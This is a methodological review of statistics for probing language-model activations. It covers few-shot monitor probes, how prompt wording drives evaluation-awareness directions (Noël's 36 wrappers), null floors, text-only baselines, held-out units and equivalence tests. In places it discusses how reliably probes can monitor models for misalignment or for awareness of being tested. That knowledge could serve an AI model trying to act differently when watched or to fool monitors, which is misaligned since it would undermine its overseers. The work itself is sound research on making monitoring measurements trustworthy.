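| 1 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gains are close to the measured ones, but trained probes may gain more than a mean difference does, because they can also use the negatives to learn which directions are noisy.

The advantage did not clearly carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to text messages, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall (the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate) by 0.031. They also kept only emails that the language model classified correctly when asked, which removes difficult cases and probably raises every score. They note that spam is an easy concept for current models and that success in detecting it does not guarantee success on complex misalignment.

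### Fitting takes fewer examples than measuring

A few examples can produce a good direction if the class means are far apart compared with the noise. In the model above, five positives are enough for an AUROC of 0.92, but the developer needs many more to measure that AUROC precisely. If she tests the probe on ten new positives and thousands of negatives, the 95% margin is about ±0.08, which is too wide to distinguish an excellent probe from a mediocre one. With 100 test positives, the margin is about ±0.03.

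Errors in the direction become harmless once they are small compared with the signal, but the error in a test score depends mainly on the number of test examples, as in Varoquaux's simulations. Stricter metrics need even more test data. With ten positives, recall can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. With 100 negatives, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the one or two highest-scoring negatives.

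Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure their gains because spam and dishonest answers are plentiful. They withheld positives from training, had many more for testing, and averaged over ten random splits. A developer with only ten real cases of misbehaviour can't do either. She might build a good monitor from those cases, but she couldn't use them to check how good it is. An average over many random draws also may not describe her ten cases, especially if they all come from one type of incident.

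The four designs compare as follows.

| Study | Fitted on | Tested on | Choice of layer | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | 100 prompts, in five folds | The prompts left out | Peak of the reported curve | Balanced accuracy 0.866, against 0.72 for a 1B model | Wide margin; the larger model may simply read prompts better |
| Frank | 48 prompts on six topics | The topic left out, with its controls | Highest mean accuracy across folds | 93.8% to 100% in eight models | Six topics, all about China |
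| Heidari and colleagues | 16 pairs | 200 separate prompts, redrawn ten times | Highest test AUROC | AUROC above 0.7 in six models | One set of pairs; the two test sources differ in style and length |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 1 to 10 positives, with up to 1,750 negatives | A separate balanced set | One fixed layer per model | Average AUROC gains of 0.045 and 0.055 | Substitute tasks with plenty of test positives |

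## Tests with new prompts and surface-text baselines

Leaving out a pair tests a readout on a new question, but usually in the old wording. In the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, for example, a rule that looks for the word "evaluator" would pick the correct member of every held-out pair without any access to a model. (They tested on other prompts, so their results don't rest on such a score.)

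An extra term in the pair model shows the problem. Let d_i(w) be the pair difference for question i in prompt wrapper w:

d_i(w) = δ + ω_w + e_i.

Here δ is the shift that every wording of the condition produces, ω_w is the additional shift from wording w, and e_i varies with the question. Averaging over more pairs shrinks only the e_i term. If all the pairs use the same wording, the mean difference converges to δ + ω_w, and the average held-out score is |δ + ω_w|², which can be large even when δ is zero. Separating δ from ω_w requires pairs in another wording.

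### Thirty-six wrappers around the same tasks

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the prompt's wording matters. He wrote six texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 wrappers around identical tasks. For each wrapper and model, he computed a mean-difference direction and scored it on 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves. The score was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. Taking the absolute value and picking the best layer both inflate scores, but earlier studies of evaluation awareness had used this score.

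The table shows three wrappers that share one evaluation text, scored on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Text for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

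A researcher who wrote the first text would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who wrote the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. According to Noël, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found a positive correlation, and a 2026 study by Manek found a negative one. Both values fall within the range that Noël produced by changing the wording.

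The wide range is weak evidence by itself, because with only four models and normally distributed noise, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely. For better evidence, Noël split the scoring prompts into random halves and computed each wrapper's slope (how fast the score rises with log model size) in both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. The slopes therefore differ mostly because of the wrappers rather than the particular scoring prompts.

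The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions computed from separate halves of the tasks in the same wrapper had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wrappers averaged 0.37. A single task was enough to recover a wrapper's direction with a cosine of 0.9925, so a researcher with 200 pairs in one wrapper would have a very precise estimate of δ + ω_w but almost no information about how much of it is δ and how much is ω_w.

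Noël estimates that 27.3% of the variance in direction is common to all wrappers, 39.9% comes from the evaluation text and 31.5% comes from the text for ordinary use. By this reference's calculation, directions from two wrappers with no text in common would have a cosine of about 0.27, compared with 0.67 if the wrappers share the evaluation text. The cosine with the common shift δ would be about 0.52 for a direction from one wrapper and about 0.83 for an average over six unrelated wrappers.

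### Why more wrappers help and more test items do not

To find out what a published score mostly reflects, Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychology for measurements that depend on the examiner's choices. It divides the variation in scores into parts. One part, σ²_m, is the variance between models after averaging over everything else. Another, σ²_mw, measures how much the differences between models change with the wrapper, and σ²_mi measures how much they change with the test items. With k wrappers and n blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

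σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where σ²_res is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means that new wrappers and items would reproduce the differences between models exactly, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum.

For the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models made up 0.8% of the total variance, and reliability with one wrapper and one block of items was 0.018. Noël's figures imply that σ²_mw is about 47 times as large as σ²_m, and σ²_mi about 3.5 times as large. Unlimited items would remove the last two terms of the denominator but leave σ²_mw unchanged, so reliability could rise only to 1/(1 + 47), or about 0.021. Unlimited wrappers with his four blocks of items would raise reliability to 0.54.

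The number of wrappers a study needs depends on how much the models differ. Noël calculates that about nine would give a reliability of 0.80 if the true differences were as large as the published ones. The differences in his own Qwen2.5 data were smaller, and no number of wrappers would have been enough without more items. His 36 wrappers contain less information than 36 independent ones because they reuse 12 texts. Treating them as independent would have raised the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

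Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to search, whether to drop whitespace tokens and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other source.

The main limitation is that the variance estimates come from four models of one family. Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlation with model size was again positive for some wrappers and negative for others, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 for Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 for OLMo-2. But the sign was more consistent than in the first family, with 67% of wrappers giving a positive correlation for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. Differences between models also accounted for a larger share of the variance, at 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. The size of the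 wrapper effect also depends on the 12 texts, since more similar texts would have produced more similar directions.

### Measured null floors

Noël also measured how high the same procedure scores when the direction contains no information about the condition. He randomly swapped the members within Manek's 204 released pairs, as in the sign-flip test, and recomputed the direction 200 times for each model. Manek's code contained two prompt formats and no record of which had produced the published numbers, so Noël ran both.

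Across four models and two formats, the average null floor was 70% to 116% of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the floors in both formats (0.220 and 0.203). For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the floor in one format and 0.2 standard deviations above it in the other. Three of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above their floor in one format, but none did in both.

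Folding and the search over layers both raise the score expected from a random direction, and the scoring prompts raise it further. For a random direction, the squared gap between the class means, measured in within-class standard deviations, averages about |g|²/tr(Σ), where g is the difference between the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance. When the two classes differ as much as multiple-choice questions and ordinary requests do, almost any direction partly separates them.

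*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used a weaker control on the same scoring prompts. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, but it scored all the random directions at the probe's best layer instead of scoring each at its own best layer.

A score below the floor doesn't show that the model lacks the information, as Noël himself points out. The floor varies so much between random draws that a modest real effect could go undetected.

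### An unstable best layer and a trend that survived

Manek also reported that the best layer's relative depth changes with model size. When Noël resampled the scoring items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the worst case. The AUROC curve was nearly flat around its peak, so small changes in the data moved the maximum. The best depth may still change with size, but a single best layer per model cannot show it. Plotting how often each layer is best across resamples would be more informative.

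The positive trend in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably* held up better. Noël estimated how much choosing the best layer had inflated each score and subtracted that amount. The correlation between score and model size across 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, because the inflation, though about 30% of a typical score, hardly changed with model size. If the 15 models were independent, the 95% interval around 0.561 would run from about 0.07 to 0.83. Noël could not test other wrappers or run the sign-flip control on these models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, so nobody has tested whether the trend survives a change of wording.

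### Classifiers that see only the text

Testing with new wrappers shows whether a readout depends on one wording. A text baseline is a classifier that uses the prompt text but no activations. It shows how much of the score simple features of the text could explain. Noël trained a classifier on counts of 725 words in the 400 scoring prompts, and it reached a held-out AUROC of 0.993. It used words such as "choice" and "would" to identify test prompts and "write" and "message" to identify ordinary ones.

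*Probing and Steering* had compared its probe with text baselines, but these used only prompt length (AUROC 0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). It concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than just spurious correlations. The word counts undermine that argument because they separate the same prompts almost perfectly. They don't prove that text is better than activations for classifying prompts, because Noël's classifier was trained on labels from the scoring set, while the probe had to transfer from other data.

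Devbunova tested the effect of format directly by rewriting ordinary requests as benchmark questions, and her probe misclassified most of them. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone instead had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout more than style. It also failed to recognise any of the conversational test questions, but recognised all of them after she balanced format across the labels in the training data.

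However, the test prompts for the balanced probe came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. Devbunova also ran it on 920 evaluation prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. It classed all of them as ordinary use, so it had not learned to detect evaluations in general.

A stronger comparison fits the probe and the text baseline to the same labels and folds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) does this for questions that small models often answer wrongly, using four baselines: word frequencies, simple text statistics such as length, those statistics plus the subject area, and all of these plus the expected difficulty of the question. The table shows the best layer's accuracy gain over the strongest baseline, in percentage points.

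| What the probe predicts | Questions | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer will be correct | All 784 in Kazei's benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | +2.4 |
| Whether the answer will be correct | 153 on obscure facts | Qwen3-1.7B | −2.5 |
| Whether the answer will be correct | PopQA, balanced samples | Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 |
| Whether the answer will be correct | PopQA, balanced samples | Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 |
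| Refusal or wrong answer | Kazei's benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Kazei's benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Kazei's benchmark | Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 |

On Kazei's own benchmark, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B added about 3 points or less for correctness, which is within the variation between folds. This estimate may be slightly too high because Kazei took the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. The larger gains show that a text baseline does not always explain a probe's success. Kazei suggests that refusal is easier to read from activations because it is determined inside the model, whereas correctness depends on whether the answer matches the facts. Llama's large gain on PopQA shows that correctness can also be read from activations in at least some models.

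*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations in Llama 3.1 8B reveal which instruction the model will follow when the system and user instructions conflict, for example when one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose. A classifier that saw only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side made which request had a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The mean-difference direction reached 0.81, logistic regression 0.92, and a mean difference corrected by the inverse covariance matrix 0.97. The plain mean difference was thus only 0.01 better than the classifier without activations, although all three methods seem to work well when compared with chance.

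The 17-point gain of the best readout may partly reflect a limit of this baseline, which adds up a separate effect for each feature. It cannot represent a conflict in which the model follows a system instruction to write JSON but not one to write prose. The random folds also put the same types of conflict in training and test data. Leaving out one type at a time would be a stricter test.

### Subtracting a text baseline

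The difference in accuracy between a probe and a text baseline is harder to interpret than it seems. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies this difference as a way to detect contamination, meaning that a model saw benchmark questions during training. The method trains a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model has not seen. To account for differences in the text, it also trains a baseline on "nuisance" features: token embeddings, character sequences, simple text statistics and another model's likelihoods. Excess separability at a layer is the probe's balanced accuracy minus the baseline's.

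In simulations without contamination, a test based on this difference gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. A larger baseline estimates more weights from the same examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe seemed to have excess accuracy. The same can happen when a researcher compares a probe with word counts on a few hundred prompts. Kazei's probes used 16 principal components per layer, while his word-frequency baseline had a feature for each token in the vocabulary, so a small gain over that baseline could come from the difference in the number of features.

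Braun's corrected test works in four steps:

1. Measure the probe's accuracy at every layer and combine the values with weights that add up to zero. The baseline's accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels, whatever its size. The result measures how accuracy changes with depth.
2. Split the unseen questions into two groups that differ in surface features about as much as the suspect and unseen questions do. Compute the same weighted sum for this placebo comparison and subtract it, because surface features can also become easier or harder to read with depth.
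3. Shuffle the labels and refit the probe to find out how large the result would be by chance.
4. Repeat the placebo comparison with different random splits, and add its variation to the error.

The second step reduced false positives from 72% to 5% in one simulation where surface features became easier to read in later layers. The fourth step mattered most on real models. Across four tests of deliberately contaminated models, the placebo estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the result under shuffled labels. Including that variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun reports no verdict on contamination. Any baseline is also an estimate, so treating it as exact overstates the comparison's precision.

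Studies with wrappers could use a simpler placebo, such as two texts that differ in wording but both describe ordinary use. A direction fitted to this contrast would show how far wording alone shifts the activations.

### When a text baseline matches the probe

A text baseline that does as well as a probe doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the probed property. Activations are computed from the prompt, so a property that a probe reads from them may also be detectable in the text. The model could represent both the concept of evaluation and the multiple-choice format. If the two always occur together in the prompt set, a readout of either would get the same score. Devbunova therefore does not claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness. Braun adds that a linear probe could miss a property stored nonlinearly or at another token position.

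Beating the baseline is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the probe used something beyond the chosen text features, and another researcher might find a better text feature. Braun recommends publishing the list of features so that others can add to it.

Prompts for which the surface text and the concept predict different labels are more informative than either score. On Devbunova's reformatted requests, for example, a probe that detects format and a probe that detects evaluation should give opposite outputs. If such prompts are hard to write, a researcher can take examples with nearly the same text-baseline score and check whether the probe still separates them.

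### Holding out a wrapper, topic or corpus

Which examples to hold out depends on the claim. An earlier section described grouping related examples to prevent leakage. Even without leakage, testing whether a readout works in new settings may require a larger held-out unit.

| Claim: the readout works on | What to hold out together | What counts as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| New questions in the same wording | The pair | Pairs |
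| New wordings of the condition | All pairs in one wrapper | Independent wrappers |
| New kinds of task | All problems from one template | Templates |
| New subjects | One topic, with its control prompts | Topics |
| Text from new sources | One whole corpus | Corpora |

When one wrapper is held out, any wrapper that shares a text with it must also be excluded from the training data. In a six-by-six design like Noël's, this excludes ten other wrappers and leaves 25 for training. The number of unrelated wrappers limits the precision of the result, however many pairs each wrapper contains. If a readout succeeds on all ten unrelated wrappers in a test, the Wilson interval for its success rate on new wrappers still extends down to 72%.

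Leaving out a topic is the right test when topic and condition might be correlated, but it doesn't help if all the topics share the same confound, as Frank's China-related topics did.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, show how much a change in the source of the texts can affect probe results. They trained probes on the activations of seven embedding models to predict how well an essay's writer knew the language. The 6,049 essays came from nine corpora in seven languages. They measured the predictions' agreement with the official levels by quadratic weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and compared the probes with a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length.

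| Test data | Average probe | Text baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of essays | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| A corpus left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The probes lost about a third of their agreement and more than two thirds of their advantage over the baseline. Much of what they had learned beyond essay length was therefore specific to the corpora. The best layer and probe type also became unstable.

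Part of the drop may come from the metric. In a random split, a probe that predicts each corpus's average level gets a positive kappa, because some corpora contain more advanced writers than others. Within a single left-out corpus, the same prediction is constant, so its kappa is 0. Computing kappa separately for each corpus in the random split too would make the two rows easier to compare.

Leaving out a corpus also changes the language, essay topics and grading at once, so a low score doesn't show which one caused the failure. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan mention another essay-scoring study that left out one essay question at a time and still reached a kappa of about 0.67, with essays from similar groups of American students. A researcher who finds a large drop on a new corpus can learn more by next holding out topics within one corpus, where the language and graders stay the same.

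## Reporting upper bounds and null results

An upper bound is a value that the quantity of interest cannot exceed, or exceeds only rarely. Researchers sometimes report a score they know is too high and call it an upper bound, but few inflated scores meet this definition. The table lists six quantities that could be called upper bounds.

| Quantity | What it limits from above | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
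| Average in-sample accuracy of a probe that minimises training errors | The best accuracy that any linear probe can reach | Independent examples from the population of interest |
| In-sample accuracy of a mean-difference direction | Nothing in general | |
| Average score of the best layer | The true accuracy at the best layer | An unbiased score at each layer |
| Pair accuracy | The same readout's AUROC on single inputs | Normal scores, content unrelated to the label, and a readout no worse than chance |
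| Upper 95% confidence limit on a held-out accuracy | That readout's accuracy, in about 95% of studies | Independent new pairs from the same population |
| Information that a model could extract from its activations | Information that it does extract | A probe built like the part of the model that reads them |

### The training-error inequality

Let Â(w) be the accuracy of probe w on the training examples and A(w) its accuracy on the whole population. Let ŵ be the probe with the highest training accuracy, and w* the probe with the highest population accuracy. Then

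No probe has a higher training accuracy than ŵ, so Â(ŵ) ≥ Â(w*). Taking expectations gives E Â(ŵ) ≥ E Â(w*) = A(w*), where the equality holds because w* does not depend on the sample.

On average, the in-sample accuracy is at least as high as the best accuracy any linear probe can reach. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved this for optimisation problems with random inputs, and also that the bound never gets looser, on average, as the sample grows. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) connects the result to machine learning, where the optimiser minimises the training loss.

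The inequality holds on average over samples, so in one unlucky sample the best training accuracy could be 78% although some probe has a true accuracy of 80%. Adding a margin for sampling error accounts for this. Suppose a researcher picks 20 directions in advance, projects 2,000 independent examples onto them, and establishes that no linear probe on these 20 numbers classifies more than 62% of the examples correctly. The probe with the highest true accuracy then also scores at most 62% on this sample, so adding the one-sided 95% margin of 1.8 points gives a valid upper confidence limit of about 64% for every linear probe on those directions. This calculation requires the true maximum training accuracy. Logistic regression may fall short of it because it minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors.

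When there are more coordinates than examples, the training accuracy is 100% for any labels. The inequality still holds, but it is uninformative because the upper bound it gives on a linear probe's accuracy is 100%.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives a different limit on training accuracy, for a network that has no information about the labels. A probe whose weights can store only P bits cannot memorise N random labels if P is much smaller than N. Following the steps of the proof gives a maximum expected accuracy of about

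1/2 + √(P ln 2 / (2N)).

The paper's argument that high training accuracy is evidence of information in the network fails in small studies. With 400 examples, the limit exceeds 100% once P, the information stored in the probe's weights, is more than about 290 bits. A probe with 4,096 weights stores about 410 bits if each weight holds a tenth of a bit.

A mean-difference direction has no such guarantee, because it does not maximise training accuracy. Suppose the condition shifts one coordinate by 1, and the pair differences in that coordinate have a standard deviation of 0.5. In a second coordinate, the pair differences have no shift but a standard deviation of 10. The true mean shift ranks 98% of pairs correctly. A direction estimated from 200 pairs averages only about 65% in-sample accuracy, because a small error in its second coordinate adds a lot of noise.

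In-sample and held-out scores can still help predict how accurate a probe would be with more data. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues) models training and test error as approaching a common value from opposite sides. If they approach it at the same rate, their average already equals that value. In the earlier example with 200 dimensions, the in-sample accuracy of 0.92 and the held-out accuracy of 0.76 average 0.84, which is the accuracy with unlimited data. With only 20 pairs, the average is 0.81 because the in-sample score has reached its ceiling. Averaging gives no useful prediction when a probe fits its training data perfectly.

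### Best layers and pair accuracy

The two-line proof also applies to a scan of layers, with layers in place of probes. If each layer's held-out score is unbiased, the highest score is on average at least as high as the true accuracy at the best layer. In a single study it can still be too low, so "optimistic estimate" is a better name than "upper bound". *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which fits mean-difference directions to passing and failing attempts at problems, reports the maximum over layers and states that the layer was chosen from the same scores without a further holdout, so readers can treat the maximum as optimistic.

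Comparisons between models also need the same number of candidate layers for each model. In preliminary runs, *Character Information in Language Models* took the maximum over every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. The final version scans 12 evenly spaced layers in every model.

Pair accuracy is at least as high as AUROC under the normal shared-content model, because variation in content lowers only the AUROC. AUROC can be higher if content is related to the label. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared a model's certainty on correct and incorrect attempts, both at the same question and at different questions. For one certainty measure, the correct attempt had the higher score in 58.3% of same-question comparisons and 80.1% of different-question comparisons. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question result because about 99%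 of comparisons involved different questions. Easy questions probably have both more correct attempts and higher certainty, which raises the AUROC. Matched pairs prevent this because every question contributes one example of each label.

A small activation study can support a claim of "at most X" only with an upper confidence limit on a held-out score. That limit applies only to the readout, training size and population of prompts tested. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a classifier restricted to three dimensions outperformed full logistic regression with up to 200 labelled examples but did worse with 500 or more. A limit measured for logistic regression on 200 examples would therefore not apply to the restricted classifier or to logistic regression on 500.

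### What a weak score leaves open

A held-out score is better evidence for a minimum amount of information than for a maximum. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) treats probing as a lower bound on the information that activations contain about a label. For two equally common labels, that information is at least

1 bit − the probe's cross-entropy on new data, in bits.

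If the cross-entropy is 0.9 bits, the activations contain at least 0.1 bits about the label. They could contain the whole bit.

A linear readout can miss information that is present in a model's activations. For example, two classes might each occupy two opposite corners of a square, with equal numbers of examples at each corner. The class means coincide, so the mean difference is zero, and no linear probe can classify more than 75% of the examples correctly. Yet if the square is centred on zero, the sign of the product of the two coordinates classifies them all correctly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in real models, where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

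*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of all attempted probes is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The strength of this evidence depends on which probes the researchers tried. Ten linear readouts fitted to the same 100 prompts share most of their weaknesses, so a nonlinear probe trained on thousands of examples would add a lot of evidence if it also failed.

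In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations inside language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers were near chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5007, but a linear probe on the activations detected the change with held-out accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in two models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the yes-or-no answer never varied, yet the confidence the model gave with its answer had an AUROC of 0.647. The null result applies only to the answers, because the models' activations did contain information about the change.

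Information can also be present without the model using it. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes a way to choose a probe's architecture so that the probe measures how much a model could extract from its activations. This is an upper bound on what the model does extract, but the paper does not establish how close the two are. The score of an ordinary linear probe fitted to 200 pairs is not an upper bound, because the model may extract more from the activations than the probe does.

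### A null result from 200 pairs

Suppose a readout fitted on other data ranks 104 of 200 new pairs correctly. The accuracy is 0.52, and the simple 95% interval is

0.52 ± 1.96 √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or about 0.45 to 0.59.

The result is compatible with no signal, but also with a true accuracy of 57%, which could matter if the question is whether the model represents the condition at all. If the 104 came from leave-one-pair-out evaluation, the interval would be wider, about 0.43 to 0.61, because the outcomes depend on one another. It is fair to report that the readout did not perform significantly above chance, but the result does not show that the activations fail to distinguish the conditions.

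To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to state the largest effect that would count as negligible and show that the data rule out anything larger. The usual method is two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. For a margin Δ around a chance accuracy of 0.5, the first test's null hypothesis is that accuracy is at least 0.5 + Δ, and the second's is that it is at most 0.5 − Δ. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that accuracy is within Δ of chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that this corresponds to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, not the 95% interval, lies between 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ, because each test is one-sided.

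For 104 correct pairs out of 200, the 90% interval for accuracy runs from 0.46 to 0.58. This result passes an equivalence test against 50% with a margin of 10 points but fails with a margin of 5. No result from 200 pairs could pass with a 5-point margin, since even 100 correct pairs would give an interval of ±5.8 points. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, a study needs about 210 new pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin, and about 860 with a 5-point margin. For leave-one-pair-out scores, dependence between the scores raises these numbers to roughly 350 and 1,400.

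### Where the margin comes from

The equivalence margin has to be chosen and justified before seeing the data, because a researcher who has already seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to compare eight models within one group because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. It repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points.

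*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* gave a weaker reason for its margin when it tested whether nonlinear probes did better than linear ones. The margin was 0.03, twice the 0.015 tolerance it had observed among its three best layers. That is larger than the variation between those layers, but it doesn't explain why a gain of 0.03 would be unimportant.

A study that did not fix an equivalence margin in advance can still report how large an effect its data exclude. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, do this for differences between versions of language models that grade research proposals. They call the result an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence. When the bound is larger than any margin they could defend, they call the finding inconclusive instead of null. They also report the smallest effect that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting,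 which is about 2.8 standard errors. For 104 of 200 pairs, the exclusion bound is 7.8 points and the smallest detectable effect is about 10.

Ferrara reports an exclusion bound of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC from 11,216 paired trials. The bound is probably this small because of unvarying answers as well as the large number of trials. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 with no scatter, so repeating the question narrows the interval without testing anything new. The bound describes the answers well, but it can't show how the models would respond to a question that made their answers vary.

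A null result also needs evidence that the procedure can find a signal. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report alterations, and the same pipeline then correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. That rules out a broken pipeline, but it is little evidence of sensitivity to weak effects. To test this in a probing study, the researcher can add a small known vector to one member of each pair, scaled so that accuracy should be 60%, and count how often the full analysis detects it.

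### A worked report

In this invented study, a researcher writes 200 pairs from ten templates, 20 pairs each, and computes a mean-difference direction in a 32-layer model. She fixes layer 20 before computing any scores. She later scans all the layers as a secondary analysis and finds the highest score at layer 14. The table lists each result with a sentence it supports and one that claims too much.

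| Result | Supported | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample accuracy at layer 20: 0.99 | "The direction ranks 99% of the pairs that produced it correctly." | "The model separates the two conditions almost perfectly." |
| The same after random sign flips: 0.98 | "The procedure reaches 98% in-sample when the labels carry no information." | "The real signal is worth only one percentage point." |
| Leave-one-pair-out at layer 20: 0.71 | "At a layer fixed in advance, a direction fitted on 199 pairs ranks about 71% of new pairs from these templates correctly (95% interval about 63% to 79%)." | "A monitor with this direction would classify 71% of conversations correctly." |
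| Best layer: 0.76 | "The highest of 32 leave-one-pair-out scores was 76%, and the same scores determined the choice of layer." | "No layer can do better than 76%." |
| Nested cross-validation: 0.70 | "Scanning 32 layers, choosing one and fitting there gives about 70% on new pairs from these templates." | "Layer 14 has an accuracy of 70%." |
| New templates, leaving out one template at a time at layer 20: 0.61 | "On templates absent from the fitting data, accuracy is about 61% (95% interval about 51% to 71%)." | "The model represents the condition whatever the wording." |

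The interval for 0.71 includes the factor of 1.28 for refitting. The interval for 0.61 is based on a sample of ten templates, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.14 in their accuracies. It barely excludes chance, and it may be too narrow because any two of the ten directions share most of their training data.

The first two rows are what one would expect from a real signal of this size, even though they look alarming together. Under the inflation formula, a no-signal accuracy of 0.98 implies an effective dimension of about 840. If the noise is equally strong in that many directions, a held-out accuracy of 0.71 corresponds to an in-sample accuracy of 0.99. The same signal would give a held-out accuracy of about 0.87 with unlimited pairs, so 0.71 is not an upper bound on the accuracy these activations could support.

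For an "at most" claim, the researcher can write: "On new templates of this kind, a mean-difference direction fitted on 180 pairs at layer 20 is at most about 69% accurate (one-sided 95% limit)." Every qualification in that sentence is necessary. An abstract with room for two numbers should give 0.71 and 0.61. If the abstract is about the condition in general, it should give 0.61 first.

Sign flips are one of several ways to get a null floor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing interpretability findings against randomised versions of the system, with options that include random weights, random rotations of the activations and shuffled labels. A rotation doesn't give a usable floor for a mean-difference direction, because it leaves every inner product unchanged and so reproduces the real score exactly. A network with random weights still receives the prompt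 text, so a high score there may reflect a difference in wording that is detectable without training.

### A reporting checklist

1. Give the number of pairs and the number of independent units above them, such as templates, topics or sources.
2. Name the unit left out in each round, and say how many duplicates or related items crossed a split.
3. List every layer, token position, penalty and type of readout that you scored, and say what determined the final choice.
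4. Report the held-out score with an interval, and say whether the interval allows for refitting.
5. Say whether the score is pair accuracy, AUROC or accuracy at a threshold. Give the AUROC as well if the paper mentions monitoring.
6. Report the null floor from sign flips, with the full search repeated after every flip.
7. Report the score on new templates or wordings, next to a text baseline.
8. For a null result, give the margin, the date or document that fixed it, and the result of a positive control.
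9. Publish the held-out score of both members of every pair, so that others can compute other metrics and compare readouts on the same pairs.

If space is short, a report should still include the held-out score with its interval, the unit left out, and the number of settings scored, because readers can use these to judge most of the problems in a small study. It can omit the in-sample score and any plot of training examples along the fitted direction.

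When data are scarce, it is better to fix the layer in advance than to scan for one, because choosing a layer separately requires extra pairs. Adding new wordings is a higher priority than adding new questions, since Noël found that more test items could not make up for a single wording. With fewer than about 50 pairs, a study cannot establish equivalence within any useful margin, so a result near chance is best reported as inconclusive, along with its interval.
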